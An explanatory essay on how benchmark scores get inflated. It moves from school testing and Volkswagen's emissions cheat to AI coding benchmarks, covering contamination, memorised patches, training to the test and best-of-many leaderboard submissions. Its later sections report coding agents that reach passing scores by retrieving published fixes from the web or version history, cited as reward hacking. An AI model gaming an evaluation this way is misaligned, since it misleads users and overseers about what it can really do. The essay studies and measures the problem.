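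Scores on Texas's state exam rose so rapidly that people called the gains the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with the state's results on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state exam, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The state exam gains would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 62nd and 69th, while the NAEP gains would move the same pupil to about the 55th. The gap between black and white pupils also shrank quickly on the state exam but grew slightly on NAEP.

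A few months earlier, another report from the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas's progress on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict. The two reports differ on how impressive the NAEP gains were, but the evidence for inflation is the gap between results on NAEP and on the state exam. Klein and colleagues found a large gap even in fourth-grade maths, where Texas improved more on NAEP than the country as a whole.

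Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state exam. Pupils' state maths scores had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another maths test. For school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, even though school averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. One possible explanation is that classmates had received similar preparation, so differences between them still reflected skill, while differences between schools largely reflected how each school had prepared its pupils. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. If this explanation is right, AI leaderboards may have the same problem, because they compare models from companies that prepare in different ways.

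### What Chicago's pupils got better at

An audit test can show that a gain failed to carry over, but not what the pupils learned instead. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) examined this in Chicago, using data on individual exam questions. From 1996–97, the city made pupils in three grades repeat the year if they still fell short of a minimum score after summer school and a second attempt. It also put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils met national norms in reading. Chicago's scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading relative to other cities in the region. Scores on the state's lower-stakes exam showed no comparable jump.

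In maths, Jacob compared years in which pupils had taken an identical form of the exam. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic and by 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. Arithmetic is relatively easy to drill, and the exam contained a lot of it. In reading, pupils improved about equally on all types of question. But they improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 on the first fifth, probably because more of them kept concentrating until the end, which raises scores without coaching or any improvement in reading.

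The state exam was an imperfect audit because it was the one Chicago's schools worried about until about 1995, and they may have been shifting their preparation away from it after that. Its scores kept rising, though no faster than before the policy, and Jacob suggests that pupils may not have lost much in other skills. Science and social studies didn't count towards the city's targets, and scores in those subjects rose only a quarter to a half as fast as in maths and reading. This fits the economic theory that rewards for measurable tasks draw effort away from other work. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where many scores didn't count.

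Some teachers or administrators cheated outright. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. They estimated that staff cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. They could not tell whether staff had changed pupils' answers after the exam, given out answers during it or taught the actual questions in advance.

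In 2002, Chicago let the researchers test their method. The city retested 117 classes under close supervision a few weeks after the official exam, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003). The table gives the average gain since the previous year in standard score points. A typical Chicago class gained 14.3 points in reading.

| Classes | Gain on the official exam | Gain on the retest |
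|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but normal answer patterns (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half of their gain within weeks. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept theirs, so a retest can also confirm that an impressive result is real.

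Cheating became more common in low-achieving classes after the policy began, but Jacob notes that it explains only a very small part of the city's gains. Most of the improvement that did not carry over must therefore have come from practices that did not break the rules.

The pressure may also have done some good. The news site K-12 Dive describes a report from Harvard and Stanford research groups in which US achievement rose from the 1990s into the years after 2002, when a federal law extended test-based accountability to the whole country. The timing doesn't prove that accountability caused the rise. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list inflation, coaching, reallocation and cheating among the harmful side effects of these policies, and better-directed effort among the intended benefits. Koretz concludes that gaps between state exams and NAEP are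 common but don't appear everywhere.

### Two cases from engineering

Car makers and chip makers also use standard test results to sell their products. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments measuring the exhaust. Two Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted roughly 5 to 35 times that limit on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering and speed to detect a laboratory test, and switched on the full emissions controls only then. The road trip was in effect an audit test, and it revealed the excess emissions because the software didn't detect that the cars were being tested.

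The second case is closer to coaching. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes a benchmark that times processors on a fixed set of real programs. In 2024, it invalidated more than 2,600 results for Intel processors because Intel's compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, had used prior knowledge of one benchmark program's code and data to speed that program up. The trick was of little use elsewhere. The overall score for the integer programs is a geometric mean across ten programs, so a trick that doubled the speed of one would raise the score by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07) even if the other nine ran no faster.

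Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during tests. Intel's compiler did make the benchmark program faster, and tuning a compiler to run real programs faster is normal engineering. SPEC's rules allow an optimisation only if it helps a class of programs larger than the benchmark itself. A school could apply the same standard by asking whether a lesson would help pupils with questions that aren't on the exam.

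### How well does the comparison fit AI?

When OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it compared training a model on the benchmark's problems and solutions to showing students a test and its answers in advance. It said the students might not memorise the answers but would certainly do better than students who had never seen them. AI developers can do this unintentionally, because the benchmark's tasks come from public code that many of them use as training data.

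In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed that this was confusing and described a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve short algorithmic puzzles. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models are like the first, only more so.

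The earlier formula, in which a score is the sum of usefulness and test-specific gain, helps explain why this sounds right. If the two students score about the same and one owes much more of the score to contest practice, that student probably has less general ability. But much of the conclusion is built into the story, because anyone who does very well after 100 hours is likely to be unusually talented. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before then, Sutskever answered that such people have an "it" factor. The story gives no reason to think that the other 9,900 hours would make anyone a worse programmer. It does suggest that a buyer comparing two scores should also ask how much preparation went into each.

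The school research supports the comparison with AI. Koretz traces score inflation to tests that take a small and predictable sample of a subject. SWE-bench Verified does this by using small bug fixes from a few Python projects. The stakes are also high because scores influence sales. Even without such stakes, developers might feel enough pressure to inflate their results. Teachers in the 1991 study felt strong pressure to raise scores without the formal penalties that later became common.

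AI models also differ from pupils in ways that could make score inflation worse. A pupil can memorise a few hundred worked examples, while a model can absorb large amounts of code and reproduce some of it word for word. A Chicago third-grader took the official exam once in spring and perhaps again in summer, but a developer can test a model as often as it likes. For example, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified to look for faulty tasks among those the model didn't consistently solve. Repeated runs make a score less noisy, but they also let a developer try many small changes and keep whichever raise the score.

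Perhaps the most important difference is that developers can use test results to train the model directly. According to Koretz, teachers can exploit a predictable exam only if they notice the pattern and know how to use it. A reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, whether or not anyone has noticed a pattern. Sutskever explains that the usual method applies the final score to every step of an attempt, and there may be thousands of steps. A teacher can decide not to teach a trick that works, but the algorithm will reinforce it unless someone changes the reward.

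Other differences make AI models easier to assess than schools. A pupil who spends an extra hour on arithmetic loses an hour of science, but a developer with enough computing power can train a model intensively on both. Audits are also easier to arrange, because anyone with access to a model can write new tasks and run them, whereas Koretz and colleagues had to persuade nervous school districts to let them in. The school studies are therefore a better guide to checking a coding score than to estimating its likely inflation. They give no reason to expect a model's inflation to match the half a school year that Koretz and colleagues found.

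### Can a test be worth teaching to?

Some educators think that teaching to the test is fine as long as the test is good. A National Academies report on mathematics assessment cites the slogan "what you test is what you get" and its author's view that modest, carefully planned changes to exams can improve what schools teach. In the debate around the 1991 study, supporters of accountability similarly argued that focusing on the test is desirable if it leads teachers to work on the broad skills that the test samples.

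Koretz discusses a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek to have schools draw each pupil's exam at random from a very large bank of questions that covers all the relevant material. Schools could even publish the bank in advance, because the best way to prepare would be to learn the subject.

Koretz agrees that exams should vary more, but he thinks they need to vary the incidental features of questions as well as the topics, including the wording, the diagrams and the size of the numbers. In New York, 11 of 12 questions on one standard about percentages took one of two forms, so a teacher could have drilled students in both. But similar questions are cheaper to write and make it easier to compare one year with the next, and unpredictable exams can provoke protests from parents and teachers. Koretz warns that if test designers ignore predictability, their estimates will be more precise but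 often badly misleading.

Hanushek's idea works for pupils because memorising 100,000 answers is much harder than learning the maths. A computer can easily store 100,000 answers in a lookup table, and memorising many of them may also be easier for a large model than learning a general method. A published bank of coding tasks could therefore be excellent practice material for a model but a poor exam. The exam would need tasks that were not in the model's training data.

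## How much of a high score comes from having seen the answers?

An AI model can get a benchmark's answers in two ways, both of which raise its score. The first is contamination, where the model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions, so the model can work partly from memory. The second is answer retrieval, where a coding agent finds the known solution on the web or in the project's files during the test instead of working it out. The two problems need different remedies. Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up a fix online but doesn't affect what the model remembers. Using new tasks keeps the model from relying on remembered answers, but an agent may still be able to find the solutions online.

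### How answers get into the training data

AI developers train on recent copies of popular public projects, like those in SWE-bench, to keep their models up to date. A fix that maintainers merged in 2019 is often still in the code years later, so a recent copy contains the answer. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. More than half of the fixes were still in those projects.

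Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, measured contamination of HumanEval and MBPP, two early benchmarks made of short Python exercises. They chose models with public training data and searched that data for programs resembling each reference solution. They found a perfect match for 3.6% to 20.8% of the solutions, depending on the benchmark and the dataset. The highest figure was for MBPP in The Stack, even though that dataset's creators had tried to filter out both benchmarks.

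StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 41.6% of the MBPP tasks. Its score fell to 33.8% when tasks whose solutions perfectly matched code in The Stack were removed, which implies that it solved about 71% of the matched tasks. The gap probably came from StarCoderBase's exposure to the answers rather than from the matched tasks being easier, because two other families of models, whose training data contained few of the MBPP solutions, generally did worse on those tasks than on the rest.

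All of these models are far weaker than current ones. Companies don't publish the training data of their leading models, so researchers have to infer what those models were trained on.

### What models can recite

In the study that led it to give up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to get a model to produce details of the task that it had not given that model, and it could change its approach after every answer. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions.

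All three models reproduced some answers:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from an issue about a Django login function, which queried the database even when the username was missing. It named the right function and wrote the exact condition from the human fix, which also covers a missing password. The hint had not mentioned passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library. It also quoted the code that the fix had removed, including the programmer's comment, word for word.
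- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID. It reproduced details of the issue and the full patch, down to the line numbers.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task was to let a Django web form edit existing records without creating new ones. The original fix added an option called `edit_only`, and the tests use that name, but the issue doesn't specify it. A programmer who saw only the issue could write a working option with another name, such as `allow_new`, and fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the name `edit_only`, describes the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and identifies the code as a development version of Django 4.1. It concludes that the parameter should be added because hidden tests will check the new behaviour. The name apparently came from Django's release notes, which describe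 a version that didn't yet exist at the time of the task.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from memory. OpenAI published one example per model and didn't say how many tasks were affected. Even a full count wouldn't be enough to work out the gain, because a model that can recite a five-line patch may also be able to write it without having seen it, in which case memory adds nothing to its score. Another model may be unable to recite the patch but remember which file to open, which could still help it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a set of 500, which gives a rough sense of scale. But GPT-5.2 could have solved some of them by guessing well, and memory could have helped it with others.

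Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar test and counted how often models showed signs of recall. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and checked its answers for details it hadn't been given. Every model they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and produced specifics of the patch or the tests on over 18%. The weaker signs include naming an affected file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often do without having seen the answer.

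Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to separate memory of the tasks from general knowledge. They gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without seeing any code. When they left out issues that mention a file path or an import, o3 still managed the following:

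| Tasks | Correct file named by o3 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% |
| Issues from other popular Python projects | 47% |

The first drop might be due to clearer task descriptions, since reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clarity. The second is harder to explain that way. The other SWE-bench tasks include many that the reviewers rejected, yet o3 did much better on them than on newer issues from the same projects. A likely reason is that o3 had memorized the older tasks.

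Liang and colleagues also showed models the code just before a change, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the human fix exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Many of these fixes are only a few lines long, so some matches may be good guesses.

### How many points does memory add?

One way to estimate this is to drop the tasks that a model has probably seen and recalculate its score. Wu and colleagues did this, using two tests to identify those tasks. The first tested whether a project was in the model's training data. They gave the model the start of a snippet that recurs in the project and checked whether it could supply a rare word that came next. Several correct answers would be unlikely by chance. The second test checked whether the fix was still in the project's code on the date the model's training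 data ends. They treated a task as contaminated if both tests were positive. The method worked well on three open models whose training data was known.

They applied it to SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries through October 2025. For most of the top ten, only 174 of the 500 tasks remained. The leading entry had solved 78.8% of the full set and 74.7% of the remaining tasks, a loss of about four points. The other nine lost roughly five to eight points.

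The remaining tasks are also harder, which explains part of that loss. Developers had estimated that 15% of them would take over an hour, compared with 9% of the full set. Reweighting the results to the original mix of difficulties reduces the leading entry's loss to about one point and the others' to between two and five. But the true effect of memory could be larger, because some of the remaining tasks may be contaminated too. An older copy of a project can contain a fix that later disappeared.

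The loss shrank from 42.5% of the original score for early models in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still reflected real progress. They also found that success on one- to four-hour tasks fell by more than 20% for each of the top ten models, and suggest that models rely more on memory when tasks are hard. That comparison is much less certain because it rests on at most 25 remaining tasks.

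Chen and colleagues kept the same tasks but disguised the code. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. GPT-5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell by 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issues made little difference.

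A disguise might also make code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%, or 19 solved tasks. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same share as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

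The disguise also removes the agent's familiarity with the code, not just its memory of the answers. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code to produce the same patch. Familiarity with Django is useful to a company that uses Django, so the whole drop in score shouldn't be counted as inflation. But no model starts out familiar with a company's private code, and a buyer who wants help with that code should probably expect something closer to the disguised score.

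### Looking up the fix during the test

An agent can look up a fix that it doesn't remember. In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported an audit of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models. Another AI model read the record of each attempt, without seeing whether the attempt had passed, and judged whether the agent had looked up the fix or worked it out.

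The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost exactly. In 9%, it searched the project's version history on the test machine, which still contained changes made after the task's date.

Agents sometimes discovered by accident that a fix existed. One was working on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, and tried to reproduce it with the copy of jq on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug, so it went looking for the fix.

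Jain then reran the benchmark with the version history removed and the internet blocked, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a percentage point.

If 63% of its successes involved retrieval, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do this, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

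Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages. These are some of the results, with each model at its highest effort setting where it has one:

| Model | Open environment | Closed environment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
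| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Closing the environment moves Composer 2.5 from second place among these five to last. It also cuts Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from about 15 points to 6, so more than half of the improvement in the open environment came from looking things up.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since its product competes with other companies' products and it promotes its own benchmark, built from non-public code, as a better alternative to public ones. But it reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the audit more believable. The 63% figure depends on an AI model's judgment, but the drops in score don't. Both depend on the prompts, because agents tried to look up answers more often when Jain told them not to stop working. Cursor's copies of the test environments also predated an update in which SWE-bench's maintainers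 removed later changes from the version history.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division studied the version history separately in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). They kept the internet off and compared SWE-Bench Pro's public test environments with cleaned copies that contained no later changes. For ten of 13 commercial models, the difference was about a point or less. GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points in the cleaned environments and Opus 4.6 lost 6.9. Qwen3-Coder Next, which anyone can download, lost 14.4.

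The prompt had a large effect in this experiment too. With the normal prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored less than two points higher in the public environments than in the cleaned ones. When the prompt included an instruction to inspect a file's history before editing, the gap grew to 17 points.

Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points here but less than one in Jain's test, where the web was closed as well. The difference may be because Gupta and colleagues' harness encourages models to use their tools a lot, and an agent that explores more is more likely to come across the fix. In any case, retrieval depends so much on the harness that it shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of a model.

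Other evaluators have found very different rates of retrieval. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs contained a success due to this kind of cheating. That figure counts only successes caused by cheating, whereas Jain's 63% includes tasks that the agent could have solved anyway. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of programming for video games, four of five agent setups retrieved the original source code when they had network access, and all four scored higher than they did without it.

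Sometimes the issue itself contains the answer, which makes the task trivial even for a model with no memory of it and no internet access. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues of 251 patches from an early agent based on GPT-4. In 32.67% of them, the issue included the complete solution. The screening for SWE-bench Verified didn't remove all such tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several that remain, in which the issue gives the gold patch and the files to change.

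### Is it wrong to look up a fix?

A good engineer searches for an existing fix before writing a new one. Copying a solution that maintainers have already reviewed saves time and is probably safer than writing another. Penalising an agent for finding the right pull request can therefore seem unreasonable, as can testing it without the internet when nobody would use it that way.

Jain agrees that some tests should give agents full access, because those tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around it. But when a benchmark is built from old public bugs, full access makes the score a mix of the ability to fix a bug and the ability to find a known fix.

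This reply is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro. Every task has a fix that was published after the version of the code the agent receives. The developers who originally dealt with the bug had no fix to look up, and neither do most people who work on private code. If a tenth of a team's bugs had published fixes and the bugs otherwise resembled those in SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max would solve about 74% of them (0.1 × 87.1 + 0.9 × 73.0). The closed score of 73.0% is therefore a much better guide for that team than the open score of 87.1%.

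Closed environments take away some legitimate help. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocked the web and counted a success as a failure if the agent had inspected the version history. The paper acknowledges that some issues link to pages or images its agents couldn't see. Agents also lose access to online documentation, but Opus 4.6 lost very little in Jain's test, which suggests that this doesn't matter much.

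*BeyondSWE* (2026) uses a compromise that seems fairer. It deletes only the changes made after the task's date and keeps the earlier history, which a developer could have read at the time. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that when an old bug returns, the earlier history may still show how to fix it. But a developer could fairly use that information too.

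### Why the estimates differ

Each method removes a different part of the advantage and changes something else along the way.

| Method | Removes memory of the answer? | Prevents lookup? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the web and the version history | No | Yes | Agents lose documentation and context |
| Use tasks newer than the model | Yes | Only if the environment is also closed | The tasks may be harder or from other projects |
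| Drop tasks the model has probably seen | Partly | No | The remaining tasks may be harder |
| Disguise the code | Partly | Not reliably | Useful knowledge of the project is lost too |

Fresh tasks, which some benchmarks collect continuously, usually produce the largest score drops, but these drops can't all be attributed to memory. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on Chen and colleagues' newer tasks. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from memory, because the newer tasks were different and probably harder. Closed environments allow a cleaner comparison because the tasks stay the same, but they don't remove what the model has memorized.

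The estimates also can't be added up. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks by skill, 10 more only by looking up the fix, 10 only from memory, and 5 by either lookup or memory. It scores 85 in an open environment. Blocking lookup alone would lower the score to 75, and so would erasing its memory of the fixes alone, so each advantage seems to add 10 points. Removing both would lower the score to 60, a loss of 25 points, not the 20 that the separate estimates add up to. A closed test on old tasks blocks lookup but not memory, so it can understate how much a model depends on access to the answers.

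### Results for newer models

The newest models seem to reach their published scores without the web. Gupta and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a newer benchmark called Deep-SWE with the internet off. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 79.5%, compared with a published 79.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 79.1%, compared with 80.0%. On Deep-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 almost exactly matched its published 74.2%, and GPT-6 Astra beat its published 74.1% by more than three points. However, the SWE-Bench Pro runs used the public environments, whose version history still contained later changes. Gupta and colleagues tested only older models in the cleaned environments, so it isn't clear how much the newer ones gain from that history.

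Contamination is harder to rule out. When OpenAI ran its questioning method on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has a note about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and that Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions screens that flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

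Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now high enough to be suspicious. Opus 5.0 averaged 96.6% in Gupta and colleagues' runs, which is about 17 failures in 500 tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers had found about 82 tasks with defects that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable model or person. Opus 5.0 must have passed at least 65 or so of these, worth about 13 points. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, and a strong model may be good at guessing what a test requires. But when a test requires a name that the issue never mentions, as in the `edit_only` case, having seen the answer is a more likely explanation than skill.

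## Do developers train and choose models for the benchmarks?

Developers can raise a model's score without leaked answers. They can train the model on similar tasks, adjust the harness until the results improve, or test many versions and publish the best score. Researchers generally treat the use of leaked answers as a violation but accept most of these other methods, some of which make models more useful. Because developers use these methods to different degrees, a higher score may reflect more preparation rather than greater ability.

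### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of training on the test's own questions. They studied 56 open models on two tests that were prominent at the time: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older models that had used the same amount of computing power. To measure this lead, they fitted the formula

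A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the point where models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

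They then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models improved a lot, some of them from the level of guessing. The newer models gained little, presumably because they had already had similar practice.

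Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created such a lead on purpose. They gave the practice material to only some copies of the older models, and those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After all the copies had a further round of practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the newer models' advantage. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they pulled ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. If they had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

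One weakness of this method is that the result can depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a small model's accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% depending on the practice set. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model trains on that question first, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, and is rewarded for giving its most common answer.

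Wang and Heckel used this method on a maths model with 7 billion parameters and on several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published results, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points. The lead almost vanished after all of them had practised, but versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. A lead that remains after equal practice is better evidence of ability.

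The first study compares models at equal computing power, but newer models have often used more, so it doesn't show that progress was an illusion. People also use a model without retraining it first. If extra practice made the model better at their own work, they benefit even if a rival could have caught up with the same practice. Most customers have little use for skill at multiple-choice questions, but practice at fixing bugs could make a model much more useful to them.

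Neither study tested coding agents. The method also requires retraining the models, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial ones, so they have to infer the size of the effect on coding scores from other evidence.

### What developers say about their training

Developers have described some of this preparation themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because technical reports began to mention such preparation around then. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training data to look more like question-answering tasks. Google, for its Gemma models, and Meta, for Llama 3, chose their training data mixes partly by checking how each mix affected benchmark scores. Choosing data this way is a subtle form of training for a test because it doesn't require writing practice questions.

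The most direct statement about coding agents comes from Meta. In a launch post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta wrote that it had trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding harness, Muse Code, so that the model would perform best with that harness. Meta also said it had greatly increased the computing power used for coding tasks and the variety of training environments, which are practice tasks with the tools to work on them and a grader to score the result.

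Researchers also publish collections of practice tasks for agents. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 tasks for agents that work by typing commands. The paper compares each task with 3,251 items from existing benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same kind of work, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check protects against contamination, but it isn't meant to exclude new tasks that exercise the same skills, so a model can still get plenty of practice for the benchmarks from a collection that passes.

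In the interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that keep producing new training environments. He thinks people take inspiration from evaluations, often inadvertently, because they want the scores to look great at launch and ask what training would help. Patel suggested that the real reward hackers might then be the researchers who focus too much on the scores. Sutskever knows the field well, but he was partly repeating what others had told him and gave no figures. His account makes it plausible that companies build environments around particular coding benchmarks, but it doesn't show which companies do so or how many points they gain.

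The strongest measurement of such a gain comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people enter any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test made of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. The developers with the most access to this data had a large advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's prompts.

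### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 anonymous versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers saw no private versions from academic groups.

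The researchers could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper's simulations are harder to rely on, because it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because the two scores could only have differed by luck.

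Coding scores also contain luck. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, and its public leaderboard averages four runs of each model, according to Epoch AI. If a model has a 74% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of its score in a single run is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 113) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 percentage points, and about 2 points for an average of four runs. The true figures are probably lower, because agents pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time. The earlier example of 20 equally good versions follows from a general formula, in which the highest of n scores will on average be

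true score + kₙ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation and kₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. With a true score of 74% and a σ of 2 points, this gives:

| Versions tried | kₙ | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 78.0% |

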